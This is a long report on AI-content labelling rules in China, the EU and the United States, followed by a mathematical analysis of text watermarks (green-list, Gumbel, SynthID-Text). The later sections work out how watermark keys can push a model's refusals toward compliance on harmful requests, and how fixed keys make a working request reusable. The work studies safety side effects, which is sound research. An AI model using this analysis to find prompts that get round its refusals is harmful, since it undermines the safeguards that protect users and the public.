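Yu Yonghe, who heads the regulator's network technology bureau, gave a fuller account in February 2026, translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. Yu accepts that watermarks are robust but considers them too complex for many small and medium-sized websites. Cost is also why the metadata records only the most recent platform to publish a file, and why platforms have no general duty to detect AI content.

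User experience influenced the visible labels. Yu argues that a notice interrupts text and audio more than it does pictures or video. The corner mark is meant to interfere as little as possible with reading and later editing. For audio, a provider can replace a spoken notice with a short rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code.

These are concerns about readers and companies. Neither the regulator's answers nor Yu's article discusses whether a mark might change which tasks a model will do or how accurately it does them. China had other reasons for not requiring text watermarks, the riskiest kind of mark, so its choice is weak evidence that anyone there judged them unsafe. The choice may not be permanent, since Yu lists watermarking among the techniques the authorities will keep developing.

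### Compliance and enforcement

According to Yu, the main AI services and platforms had largely complied within four months. Services including Doubao, DeepSeek and Qianwen had labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content and supplied over 1 billion labelled files. Social media and video platforms had added notices to more than 220 million items. These totals don't include a count of unlabelled content, so they can't be used to calculate what share complies.

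Yu also cites a survey of internet users by the secretariat of the national cybersecurity standards committee, conducted a month after the rules took effect. 76.4% of respondents had clearly noticed more labels, and 60% thought the labels worked as a warning and helped them recognise AI content. The same committee issues the technical guides for the labels, so it was partly assessing its own work. The survey also measured people's impressions rather than whether they could tell labelled and unlabelled content apart.

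On 28 April 2026, the regulator announced action over AI labelling failures in three products from ByteDance, which also makes Doubao (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). The products were the video editor CapCut, the character-chat app Catbox and the image and video generator Dreamina. Local authorities summoned the operators, ordered corrections and penalised the staff responsible. Reuters noted that the regulator gave no details of the penalties.

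Most of the larger enforcement figures combine missing labels with other offences. Li's *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (2026) called a February action the first major one disclosed under the labelling rules, but TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) lists impersonation and invented incidents among its targets. A count of short videos in MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026) also includes staged marketing and dramatised scenes.

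A broader campaign against AI misuse began in April. Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) reports the results of the campaign's first phase, and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) those of the second.

| Announced in 2026 | Target | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Unlabelled and deceptive AI content | 13,421 accounts penalised; over 543,000 items removed | TechNode |
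| March | Short videos on six platforms | Over 37,000 removed; labels added to over 600,000 | MLex |
| April | Labelling failures in three ByteDance products | Corrections ordered; staff penalised | Jiang |
| By September | AI misuse, first phase | Over 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts dealt with; over 6 million items removed | Hong Kong China News Agency |
| September | AI misuse, second phase | Over 2,400 sites and apps and 49,000 accounts dealt with; over 5.61 million items removed | Xinhua |

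The regulator's notice on the second phase, in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), describes seven types of typical case. They include fake disaster scenes, face-swapped celebrities, violent videos and sexually explicit chatbots, but none consists only of a missing label.

In March, regulators also told 12 major platforms to test and improve their tools for labelling content, according to Yicai Global (2026). *Review and Positioning of AIGC Labeling Obligations*, a paper by Chinese legal scholars, criticises the Measures for overlapping duties, inconsistent standards and a lack of remedies, and calls for clear principles on handling wrongly labelled content.

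## The United States: voluntary commitments, state laws and federal objections

No federal law in the United States requires companies to mark AI output. Marking depends on promises companies made to the White House in 2023 and on state laws such as California's. Neither the promises nor California's law covers text, for reasons that have little to do with how a watermark might affect a model.

### The promise of July 2023

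On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments on AI safety. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) quotes the fifth commitment, which was to help users understand whether "audio or visual content" is AI-generated. The companies could do this with watermarks, records of origin or both.

Some press reports described a wider promise than the companies had made. Deutsche Welle's *AI: White House says tech giants agrees to watermark content* (2023) listed text among the things the companies would mark, but also quoted a White House official as saying that the promise "applies to audio and visual content". The official was right, because the commitment doesn't mention text. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), an analysis of a state bill, reproduces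 it in full.

The commitment also leaves out the default voices of AI assistants and content that people can easily tell from reality. The mark has to identify the service or model that made the content, but not the user. Each company agreed to build a tool for checking whether its system had made a particular picture or recording.

The voluntary commitments set no deadline for developing a marking method. A company had to mark output only from systems it introduced after developing its method, so a company that took a long time could release many systems with unmarked output without breaking its commitment.

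Even so, watermarking was one of the easier commitments to check. *Bravo to AI Companies That Agreed to Voluntary Commitments*, a 2023 letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes most of the others as vague and treats watermarking as a test of the voluntary approach. Some companies did act on images. By April 2024, OpenAI had announced that it would add C2PA metadata to ChatGPT's images, and Meta had promised to label AI images when it could detect such signals, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

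### The executive order and the NIST report

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, included text in its definition of generative AI, alongside images, video and audio. It also called for a report on ways to authenticate, label and detect synthetic content. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the federal government, published the report, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues, 2024), in November 2024. The report gives an overview of the technical approaches, including watermarks and records of origin.

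The order's list of topics for the report included testing the software that marks and detects content, but not testing the model whose output is marked. NIST was therefore not assigned to check the model's accuracy or refusals.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, two months after the report came out. The report was guidance and did not require companies to mark anything.

### OpenAI's unreleased text watermark

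While the White House was collecting voluntary commitments on audio and visual content, OpenAI was developing a watermark for ChatGPT's text. The Decoder (2024), summarising a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reported in August 2024 that the company had discussed the project for about two years and had had a usable version for about a year. Releasing it was reportedly "just a matter of pressing a button".

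OpenAI's watermark subtly changed how ChatGPT chose its next words, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*. Internal documents put its effectiveness at 99.9%. That figure could be the share of AI text the detector caught or the share of human text it correctly left alone. In the second case, the detector would wrongly flag 0.1% of human text, so a university that checked 100,000 human-written essays would accuse about 100 students.

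OpenAI was cautious about watermarking ChatGPT's text partly because anyone could remove the watermark by having another AI model reword the text, although it survived simple paraphrasing. The Hans India's *OpenAI Opts Out of Watermarking ChatGPT Text Amid User Concerns* reports that the company also worried watermarking would stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language.

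OpenAI's surveys also suggest a commercial reason not to watermark ChatGPT's text. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the *Journal*'s account of two from April 2023. In a worldwide survey, people supported an AI detection tool by four to one. Among ChatGPT users, 69% expected detection technology to lead to false accusations of cheating, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't.

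Many summaries of the survey omit the condition about a rival. Because of that condition, the 30% figure reflects how respondents say they would react if only one company watermarked, and it is weak evidence of what would happen if every chatbot company did. People also don't always do what they tell a survey they will do. But a company that took the figure at face value would have good reason to wait for its competitors to watermark first, and its competitors would have the same reason to wait.

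A voluntary commitment does little to solve that problem unless it covers the costly step and all the main competitors take part. The White House commitment did not cover text, so OpenAI did not break it by withholding its text watermark. OpenAI and several of its main competitors have since signed the EU's Code.

OpenAI's reported reasons concerned evasion, fairness and customers. Its decision is therefore not evidence that the watermark made ChatGPT less accurate or less safe.

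### How text dropped out of California's law

California's AI Transparency Act began as SB 942, a bill that state senator Josh Becker introduced in January 2024. The original version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024), was a statement of intent to help consumers recognise AI-generated "images, audio, video, or text".

By March, the bill required providers to put a visible notice in AI text and to offer a public tool for recognising text from their own systems. It also required a hidden mark in images, audio, video and multimedia, but not in text. An industry coalition nevertheless objected that "there isn't a program that can watermark text", and asked legislators to remove the references to it. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, repeated the objection in June in its *Floor Alert CA SB 942 Oppose as amended* (2024).

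OpenAI had such a program by then but had not released it, and Google began watermarking Gemini's text the same year. The coalition's argument about reliability was stronger, since the marks then available were easy to break.

California's legislators dropped text from the AI Transparency Act. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis, *California AI Transparency Act*, explains that embedding disclosures in text was "not yet feasible at scale". The committee also noted that the phrase "other digital content" might accidentally bring text back in, and suggested clarifying it. The final Act lists only images, video, audio and combinations of them.

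The same analysis mentions logging as another way to recognise a system's output. To protect privacy, the provider could store only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of each item. But this works poorly for text because changing a single comma produces a completely different hash.

In 2024, legislators gave feasibility as their reason for leaving text out. That reason will no longer apply if they come to believe that text watermarks work, and they did not cite effects on the model as another reason.

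### What the Act now requires

The Act was due to start on 1 January 2026, but an amending law, AB 853, moved the date to 2 August 2026. The National Law Review describes the delay as an effort to match the EU's timetable. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) confirms that the first duties took effect on the new date.

The requirements changed eight weeks later, when another bill by Becker, SB 1000, became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately. The amended text (CalMatters, 2026) keeps the hidden mark (a "latent disclosure") but no longer requires providers to offer a visible one (a "manifest disclosure").

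| Subject | From 2 August 2026 | Since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Public generative AI systems with over 1 million monthly visitors or users | Public generative AI systems of any size |
| Content covered | Images, video, audio | Images, video, audio |
| Hidden mark | Required | Required |
| Visible label | Provider must offer it as an option | No requirement |
| Free checking tool | Provider's own | Provider's own or a suitable third party's |

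The hidden mark must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It can contain these details itself or link to a permanent web page that lists them. It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Metadata alone may not meet that condition, so a careful provider would probably also add a watermark to the pixels or the sound.

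Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act Becomes Operative* lists later start dates of January 2027 for large online platforms and sites that host AI models, and January 2028 for makers of cameras and recorders.

The definition of a generative AI system includes systems that write text, as TechInformed points out, but the duties apply only to other media. A company whose chatbot produces only text therefore does not have to mark its output.

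*California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (Office of Senator Becker, 2026) includes a statement by Bontcheva and two other chairs of the group that drafted the EU Code's marking rules, who describe those rules as aligned with California's. This is broadly true for images, video and audio, but the Code also calls for a watermark on text, while California has no marking requirements for text.

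### Which side effects California considered

In its analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee reported that people could remove or forge the marks that identify AI content, or use them to discredit real images, and that detectors often mistake human writing for AI writing. Neither this analysis nor the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), which deals with SB 1000, discusses whether marking could make a model less accurate, less safe or worse at writing.

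One reason may be that the Assembly's analysts defined an invisible watermark as data embedded "in a manner that does not noticeably alter the content". For a photograph, meeting that definition settles most of the question of whether the watermark affects the output. A text watermark could meet it and still change the model's refusal rate, because readers would not notice the change.

The 2026 analysis repeats the 2024 explanation of watermarks almost unchanged, including the remark that how to watermark text is "far less clear". This suggests that the committee did not reconsider text watermarking, which is understandable because SB 1000 did not concern text.

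In June 2026, the advocacy group Disability Rights California warned that people with conditions such as ALS use AI voices in place of their own, and that a mark could present their words as synthetic and reveal their disability. California's legislature responded by exempting systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029, with a $50,000 penalty for companies that falsely claim the exemption.

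Visible labels were dropped from the bill for a different reason. Becker argued that they encourage people to trust anything unlabelled and suspect anything labelled, whether or not either reaction is justified. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which welcomed much of the bill, objected that a visible label is the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from.

Another California bill, AB 3211, which did not become law, would have required providers to put "maximally indelible" watermarks in all synthetic content, including text. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), outside experts would have tested the watermarks before each release and every year afterwards by trying to remove them or add them to human work.

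AB 3211 would have required providers to publish summaries of those tests, in some respects a broader disclosure than the EU's Code calls for, but the tests covered only the marks. Like the Code, the bill would have rewarded watermarks that bias a model's output more strongly, without requiring providers to measure the effect on the model.

### State laws and "truthful outputs"

One federal objection concerns model output. In Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, President Trump directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to issue a policy statement on state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The statement was to explain when federal law overrides, or "preempts", such laws (Jung, 2026, *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*).

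The legal argument is based on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids deceptive business practices. Under this argument, people who ask a chatbot a question expect its most accurate answer, so a company that a state forces to give a less accurate one would mislead its users and break federal law. The federal law would prevail because the company could not obey both. The order's example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which Colorado has since revised.

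The FTC published a proposed statement in July 2026 and took comments until the end of that month. Its main idea, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), is to use Section 5 against companies that distort their systems' outputs to serve undisclosed aims instead of giving users what they ask for or reasonably expect. The executive order also told the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Justice Department set one up in January 2026.

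Critics found the draft's section on state laws weak. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* argues that the draft sets out an aggressive theory for policing AI companies but makes no meaningful case for overriding the states. The International Center for Law & Economics told the FTC that it knew of no relevant state AI law that made it impossible to comply with the FTC Act as well. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* reads the draft as allowing a company to comply with both by telling users, prominently and persistently, that its system puts compliance with a state law ahead of the accuracy they might expect.

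The federal argument applies poorly to California's Act, because the Act requires providers to attach a true statement of origin to pictures and recordings and has no effect on a chatbot's written answers.

A state law requiring text watermarks would be more open to challenge. If a chatbot gave the wrong date for a battle in 2% of its answers and a biasing watermark raised this to 3%, the state would have forced the company to give fewer true answers, and the company could prove it with its own test results. With a distortion-free watermark, the error rate would stay at 2% when averaged over all keys, and the company would have little basis for complaint. The outcome would depend on comparing the marked and unmarked models, which none of the marking laws described so far requires.

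The FTC's theory could arguably apply to watermarks that no state requires. Anthropic, for example, watermarks Claude's text for American users as well as European ones. If a company's watermark made its model's answers less accurate and the company did not disclose this, the FTC could accuse it of distorting outputs for an undisclosed purpose. The FTC would then have a reason to act on damage to a model's answers, which Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act does not give regulators. A company could reduce this risk by disclosing the watermark and its effect on accuracy, but it would have to measure that effect first.

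### Can a state compel a label?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Industry groups have cited these limits in opposing California's technology bills, including those on labelling, according to Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025).

Their best-known precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that these reports were probably compelled speech. It applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few rules pass that test.

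Defenders of labels can respond by citing an older Supreme Court case, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). It allows a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in commercial speech if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. Whether a particular system generated an image, and when, is a matter of fact, while deciding what counts as hate speech involves a contested opinion.

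The burden a label places on speech still matters in court. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive election content. The law required parody videos to carry a label at least as large as the largest text on screen, which could have covered the whole picture. A small icon would be easier to defend, and a hidden mark easier still, since viewers don't see it. SB 1000 probably made California's Act easier to defend by dropping visible labels, although Becker gave other reasons for the change.

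A text watermark conveys information as factual as a label's, but it is made of the words themselves, so a state that required one would influence how a text is written. A provider could argue that this is more intrusive than a notice beside the text. The state could reply that the software already picks among likely words at random, which is a stronger answer for a distortion-free watermark than for one that biases word choice.

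The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the First Amendment also limits the FTC's power to penalise AI companies for what their models say.

### Marking bills in Congress

Becker largely modelled SB 942 on a federal bill, the AI Labeling Act of 2023, by Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy. The federal bill lapsed in January 2025, when the congressional term ended. In April 2025, another group of senators reintroduced the COPIED Act, which would direct NIST to develop standards for watermarks and records of origin. Any bill the current Congress does not pass will lapse in January 2027.

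## What mathematical proofs show about watermarked text

Mathematicians can prove some of a watermark's effects without knowing what the model has learned, because the watermark is a short, exact procedure for choosing the next token from probabilities the model has already computed. Proofs show that some watermarks change how often a model refuses, while others leave the refusal rate unchanged when averaged over all keys. But a company uses only a few keys, and the rate for those can be quite different from the average.

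*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) divides most watermarks added during generation into biasing and distortion-free ones. The green-list method is biasing, while the Gumbel method of computer scientist Scott Aaronson is distortion-free. Google's SynthID-Text, which picks each token through a kind of knockout tournament, is also normally distortion-free.

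### The green-list method

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the green list, and many later biasing watermarks build on it. It acts on logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before software converts them into probabilities. If token k has logit l_k, its probability is

p_k = exp(l_k) / Σ exp(l_i),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding 2 to one token's logit multiplies its odds against the others by e², or about 7.4.

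For each new token, the method works as follows:

1. The model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary.
2. Software combines the preceding token or tokens with the key to produce a seed for a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary at random into a green list, which contains a share γ of the tokens, and a red list, which contains the rest.
4. The software adds a fixed amount δ to every green logit, converts the logits into probabilities and samples a token.

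A detector that has the key can rebuild the lists from the text alone, without the model or the prompt. It counts the green tokens, g, in a text of T tokens and calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. With T = 200 and γ = 0.25, an unmarked text should contain about 50 green tokens. A text with 80 has a z of about 4.9. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4 and calculate that about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would exceed it.

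That calculation approximates the count of green tokens with a bell curve, which is slightly wrong in the tails. Under the bell curve, the chance that an unmarked text contains 80 or more green tokens is about one in 2 million, while an exact calculation for independent tokens gives about one in 450,000. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also warns that z-scores produce more false positives than expected.

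Repetition can also inflate the count of green tokens. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a journalist who writes the name thirty times adds thirty green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

### What a green list does to a refusal

In the earlier example, a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time and complies the other 5%. Suppose it has only two possible opening tokens, one for refusing and one for complying. Each is green with probability one half, and the watermark adds 2 to the logit of a green token.

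If the compliant opening is green and the refusal is red, the compliant opening's new probability is

(0.05 × 7.39) / (0.05 × 7.39 + 0.95) ≈ 28%.

If the colours are the other way round, the probability falls to 0.7%. If both openings have the same colour, the boost cancels out and the probability stays at 5%. The four colour combinations are equally likely, so the average over all keys is 9.7%, nearly double the original rate.

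On average, the gains outweigh the losses because the compliant opening has 95 percentage points to gain and only 5 to lose. By the same arithmetic, if the model wrongly refuses a harmless request 5% of the time, the watermark also raises that rate to 9.7% on average. When the model chooses between two tokens, a green list on average raises the probability of the less likely one. In a well-trained model, that token often leads to the behaviour that training was meant to suppress.

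Kirchenbauer and colleagues prove an upper limit on the distortion. Averaged over all possible lists, the marked text can be at most 1 + (e^δ − 1)γ times as surprising to the original model as the model's own text. By the same reasoning, any one token's probability can rise on average by at most that factor, which is 4.2 here. A 5% chance of compliance can therefore rise to at most 21% on average, which is not a very reassuring limit.

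They also argue that the method has little effect when one token is the clear favourite, since it will remain the favourite even if it is red. This is right for near-certainties. An "Obama" with a probability of 99.9% falls to 99.3% at worst. But a refusal that falls from 95% to 72% also remains the favourite, and it will be chosen less often because the software samples from the probabilities instead of always taking the most likely token.

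### Aaronson's Gumbel method

In Aaronson's *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, given in 2022 while he was working at OpenAI, he described a watermark that leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes how the software draws from them. From the key and the last few tokens, it computes a number r between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. It then picks the token with the largest value of

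log p − log(−log r),

where p is the token's probability. The same token also has the largest r^(1/p), which is easier to calculate by hand.

In the weather sentence, "overcast" has a probability of 60% and "grey" has 40%. Suppose the key gives "overcast" the number 0.5 and "grey" the number 0.7. Then "overcast" scores 0.5^(1/0.6), or about 0.31, and "grey" scores 0.7^(1/0.4), or about 0.41, so "grey" wins despite being less likely. With different preceding words, the key would give different numbers, and "overcast" would usually win.

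When the r values are random, each token wins with a probability of exactly p, a standard result known as the Gumbel-max trick. The selection works as if each token had an alarm clock set to ring after a random time of −log(r)/p, and the first to ring won. A token that is twice as likely rings in half the time on average, and each token's chance of ringing first is exactly p.

Software detects the watermark by recomputing r for each token in the text and adding up log(1/(1 − r)). The total averages 1 per token for unmarked text and is higher for marked text, because winning tokens tend to have high values of r.

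In the refusal example, the Gumbel method chooses the compliant opening only when its random number is unusually high. If the refusal's number is 0.5, the compliant opening's must be above about 0.96. Across all keys, the method chooses the compliant opening exactly 5% of the time, so it avoids the green list's average shift from 5% to 9.7%.

In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* (2026), Aaronson argues that watermarking and quality need not conflict, because nearly every output was already a random pick from an enormous number of possibilities, "all of them about equally good". This is persuasive for most prose. The theorem also applies when the possible replies differ in quality, as a refusal and instructions for a burglary do. Averaged over keys, bad replies are as rare as they would be without the watermark.

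### SynthID-Text's tournament

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the watermark that Google uses in Gemini. According to Anthropic, Claude's is a version of the same method. In a three-round tournament, the software chooses each token like this:

1. It combines the key with the last four tokens to produce a seed.
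2. It draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, allowing repeats. In the weather sentence, it might draw "overcast" five times and "grey" three times.
3. It uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1.
4. It pairs the candidates at random and keeps the one with the higher score in each pair, breaking ties at random.
5. It repeats the process with new scores for the four survivors, then for the final two. The winner becomes the next token.

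The detector recomputes the scores and averages them over all the tokens and rounds. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text. Dathathri and colleagues use 30 rounds in most of their experiments. Drawing the candidates for that many rounds would require over a billion per token, so a practical version instead calculates how each round changes the probabilities.

A single round shows why the average probability doesn't change. Suppose the compliant opening starts with a 5% probability and the refusal with 95%. If the compliant opening scores 1 and the refusal scores 0, the compliant opening wins if it appears at least once in the two draws, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If the scores are reversed, it wins only if it appears in both draws, which has a probability of 0.05², or 0.25%. These probabilities average 5%, and if the scores are tied, the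 probability stays at 5%.

This works for any number of tokens. If q is the combined probability of all the tokens that score 1, one round changes a token's probability from p to p(2 − q) if it scores 1, and to p(1 − q) if it scores 0. Averaged over random scores, the token's probability is still p. A round therefore acts like a green list whose boosts and penalties cancel on average. *BiMark* (2025) also turns green lists into an unbiased watermark, using a coin flip to decide which tokens are green.

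The cancellation requires exactly two competitors in each match. With three, the compliant opening's chances are 14.3% when the scores favour it and about 0.01% when they count against it. Counting the ties, the average rises to 6.1%. Dathathri and colleagues call this configuration "distortionary" and suggest it when strong detection is important enough to justify some loss of quality.

### One key and the same preceding tokens

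Averages over all keys give little information about any single key. The table shows how the probability of the compliant opening varies from key to key in the refusal example.

| Method | Probability of the compliant opening under different keys | Average over keys |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 5% | 5% |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 28% for a quarter of keys, 0.7% for a quarter, 5% for half | 9.7% |
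| One tournament round, two competitors | 9.75% for a quarter of keys, 0.25% for a quarter, 5% for half | 5% |
| Gumbel | 100% for 5% of keys, 0% for 95% | 5% |

A company has to keep its keys because its detector needs them. With a fixed key and the same preceding tokens, the Gumbel method computes the same numbers and so makes the same choice every time. If someone sends the harmful request a hundred times, an unmarked model complies about five times, while a marked one complies either never or always, depending on the key. Verma and colleagues note that fixed seeds produce identical outputs. A 30-round tournament has a similar effect because, for a given key, its successive shifts usually push the probability of complying close to 0% or 100%.

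Over many different requests, the overall rate of compliant openings can still be about 5%. Suppose 1,000 harmful requests all have the 95/5 split and each leads to different random numbers. Under one key, about 50 of them will always get the compliant opening and about 950 never will.

Even then, the watermark changes the risk from an individual request. Someone who sends the same request to an unmarked model twenty times has a 64% chance of getting the compliant opening at least once. With a fixed-key Gumbel watermark, the chance stays at 5% however often they repeat the request, so simple retries don't help. But once someone finds one of the 50 requests that work, they can share it and it will keep working.

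#### When different prompts share random numbers

The watermark's random effects average out only if different requests lead to different random numbers, and deriving those numbers from a short window of preceding tokens doesn't guarantee this. SynthID-Text's published settings use four tokens. If two replies contain the same four tokens in a row, the candidates for the next token get the same scores in both, whatever the users asked. Keyvan (2026) points out in *AI text watermarking and quality loss* that ordinary writing is full of short phrases that could cause this.

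The risk may be greatest at the start of a reply. Chat software commonly inserts the same few formatting tokens before every reply, to separate the user's turn from the model's. If those tokens fill the window, the opening of every reply uses the same random numbers. In the simplified example, all 1,000 harmful requests would then get the compliant opening or none would. Real models have many possible openings, with probabilities that vary from prompt to prompt, so their replies would be less strongly correlated, but a single unlucky key could still push many of them in the same direction.

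A provider could avoid this problem by sampling the first four tokens of a reply in the ordinary way, which would leave the opening unaffected by the watermark. For those tokens, the window includes text from before the reply. A detector that receives only the reply usually can't rebuild their seeds, so marking them adds little or nothing to detection.

Using several keys also helps. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest choosing one at random for each reply, mainly to make the watermark harder to reverse-engineer. With 20 keys, on average one would give the harmful request the compliant opening, and there is about a 36% chance that none would. The detector would have to try all 20 keys and use a stricter threshold to avoid more false positives.

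#### Masking repeated contexts

Dathathri and colleagues use a method called repeated context masking. The software keeps a list of the four-token windows it has already used for watermarking. When a window comes up again, the software samples the next token normally. Without this, when a reply returns to an earlier phrase, the software may keep making the same choice afterwards and the text may fall into a loop.

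The setting K is the number of replies for which the software keeps its list of marked windows. With K = 1, as in most of the experiments, it clears the list after each reply. This prevents loops within a reply but doesn't stop two replies from sharing numbers. With K = 10, the software checks the windows it marked in the current reply and the previous nine. If a window occurs in every reply, the software marks it once in every ten replies and samples normally in the other nine.

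A longer memory brings the watermarked model closer to the original, but it also leaves more tokens unmarked and makes the software more complex. A provider with millions of users would also have to decide whether its servers should share one list.

### Guarantees for one reply and for many

Developers have used "distortion-free" for several different guarantees. Dathathri and colleagues distinguish them by how much text each covers:

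- A **single-token** guarantee says that, averaged over random seeds, the next token has the same probabilities as before.
- A **single-sequence** guarantee says that, averaged over keys, every complete reply has the same probability as before.
- A **multi-sequence** guarantee says the same of every possible set of replies, up to a stated number.

In symbols, the single-sequence guarantee is

E_k[P(y | x, k)] = P(y | x),

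where x is the prompt, y is a reply, k is the key and E_k is the average over keys. A tournament with two competitors satisfies the single-token guarantee. Masking with K = 1 extends it to a single sequence, and larger values of K extend it to K sequences.

A watermark can leave the probability of each individual reply unchanged but still alter the probability of getting the same reply twice. Suppose an unmarked model has a 5% chance of beginning its reply to a harmful request with a compliant opening. If someone sends the request twice, the chance of getting that opening both times is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. With a fixed-key Gumbel watermark and no memory between replies, the second opening copies the first, so the chance is 5%, twenty times as high.

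This matters for safety methods that depend on several independent attempts. A provider might generate four replies and send the one that a second model rates safest, but this doesn't help if all four are identical. Keyvan raises a similar problem with checking facts by asking the same question repeatedly, because agreement is weaker evidence when the answers were generated with the same random numbers. According to the supplement to the SynthID-Text paper, which Keyvan quotes, the single-sequence guarantee "does not necessarily preserve diversity across multiple responses".

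Verma and colleagues measured changes in safety and refusals even with a Gumbel watermark. They attribute these changes to the constraint on randomness, which alters how each reply unfolds. The Gumbel theorem implies that this constraint can't change the single-reply average over all keys, but it can cause a lasting shift under the particular key in use, especially if many test prompts share their preceding tokens. If a shift persisted across many keys, the more likely cause would be software that departs from the exact algorithm.

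### Why predictable text carries little watermark

When one token is nearly certain, as in the "Mathematica" example, the watermark barely affects which token the model picks, and that token gives the detector almost no evidence. Aaronson's 2022 lecture uses the example of a list of the first hundred prime numbers, which any competent model would write the same way.

The amount of evidence each choice adds depends on its entropy. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) prove that, with a close relative of the Gumbel method, a choice between two options adds an average of exactly ln(2) × H to the detection score, where H is the entropy in bits.

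| Choice | Entropy (bits) | Average addition to the detection score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% "overcast", 40% "grey" | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 95% refusal, 5% compliance | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 99.9% one token, 0.1% another | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The middle row shows that a watermark still acts on decisions about safety when the model is fairly sure, although a refusal provides less evidence of the watermark than the weather example does. Leaving such decisions unmarked would weaken detection only slightly in a long text, but the software would first have to recognise them.

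Kirchenbauer and colleagues prove a related result for green lists, using a measure they call spike entropy:

S = Σ p_k / (1 + c·p_k),

where c depends on the settings. It is lowest when one token has all the probability. For 200-token texts from OPT-1.3B, a small open model, their theorem predicted at least 142 green tokens with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. They counted 159.5 on average.

In that experiment, the detector caught 98.4% of the marked texts. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues set aside the quarter with the lowest entropy, it caught all the rest. The texts it missed often followed a rigid template, such as a list of match times, or closely copied human writing that the model had memorised.

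### Stronger marks and greater distortion

A provider can detect a green-list watermark in more texts by increasing δ. The next table shows Kirchenbauer and colleagues' detection rates for texts of about 200 tokens, the length at which the EU's Code starts to require a watermark, alongside the refusal example calculated for the same settings. Half the vocabulary is green in every case.

| δ | Marked texts detected | Compliant opening, average over keys | Compliant opening, least favourable quarter of keys |
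|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no watermark) | – | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 76.7% | 6.1% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 98.4% | 9.7% | 28% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 24.7% | 89% |

Increasing δ from 2 to 5 raises detection by about one text in a hundred and multiplies the average chance of a compliant opening by 2.5.

Distortion-free watermarks are limited by the available entropy. Adding rounds to a two-competitor tournament strengthens the evidence without changing the average probabilities, but each round uses up some of that entropy, so later rounds contribute less. Once the entropy is exhausted, the provider can get more evidence from a text only by distorting it, for example by adding a third competitor to each match. The provider can also improve detection by masking fewer repeated contexts, but this makes replies more alike.

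### Undetectable watermarks

Christ and colleagues set a stricter standard. A tester has access to two systems and can send them any prompts, choosing each one in light of earlier replies. The first system is the original model. The second is either another copy of the original or the watermarked version, and the tester has to work out which. The watermark is undetectable if, for every efficient test D,

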